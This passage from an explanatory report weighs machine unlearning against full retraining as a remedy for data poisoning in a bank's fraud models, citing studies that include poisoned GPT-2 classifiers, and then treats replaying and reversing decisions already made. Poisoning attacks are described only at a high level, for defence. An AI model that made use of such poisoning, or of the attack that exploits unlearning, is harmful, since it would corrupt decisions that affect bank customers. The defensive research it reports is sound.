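Retraining a large neural network is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen records by adjusting the existing model. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter much more for the bad records than for the others. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed the effect of the white patch when only 10% of the altered images had been identified. However, it lowered accuracy on other images by about nine percentage points on one dataset and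 three on another, and it failed completely on the swapped labels. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports a modified version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Unlearning can fail even when the defender knows every bad record. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model used to classify film reviews. Each method was given the complete list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method removed the effects of every attack.

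In an attack meant to make the image classifier useless, 750 poisoned images reduced its accuracy to 81.7%. Continued training on clean images raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that the researchers got by retraining from scratch. The same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular cases, although overall accuracy stayed competitive. A bank that stopped an attack, kept training on clean data and saw accuracy recover could still have a model that approves the attacker's payments.

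Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned data move a model further than ordinary data do, and in a direction that training on clean data doesn't reverse. They tested both hypotheses only on simple linear and logistic models.

Later studies report mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. *Position* (2026) also says that existing methods often fail to remove poisoning, but bases this on the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. In tests on artificial data, *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) reports removing the effect of contaminated points (50 in one example) from a logistic regression and a small neural network. An attacker can also exploit unlearning itself. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data whose removal causes so much error in the adjusted model that the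 owner has to retrain it in full, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

Most of these experiments used images, and none used bank data. Banks can usually retrain decision-tree fraud models in full at modest cost. The hard part for those models is finding the bad records, so data lineage is probably a better investment than unlearning. Unlearning would matter more to a bank that has trained a large language model on its own data, and for such a model the evidence favors retraining from an earlier clean version.

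### Decisions already made

Restoring an earlier version of a model doesn't recover money the model sent to the wrong account, and an applicant it refused may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. To find such cases, the bank needs a record of each decision, including the input, output and model version. For generative and agentic systems, the National Law Review's list adds sources, tool calls, approvals and overrides.

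Suppose the bank used poisoned versions of its model to approve or block 210,000 payments between 3 and 24 March. When it replays them on the 2 March version, 600 decisions change. The poisoned versions approved 200 payments that the older version blocks, and blocked 400 that it approves. Some of these differences reflect what the model correctly learned in March, so staff have to examine all 600 individually before the bank recovers money or compensates anybody. Replay also misses errors that both versions made.

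The March data also lack outcomes for the payments the bank wrongly blocked, even after it has removed every poisoned record.

Some decisions cannot be reversed, so the bank can reduce A by delaying them while the cause is uncertain. It might hold transfers above $10,000 to new payees for a day and let smaller ones through. If 50 transfers a day meet that description and one is fraudulent, the hold also delays 49 legitimate transfers, some of which may be for house purchases.
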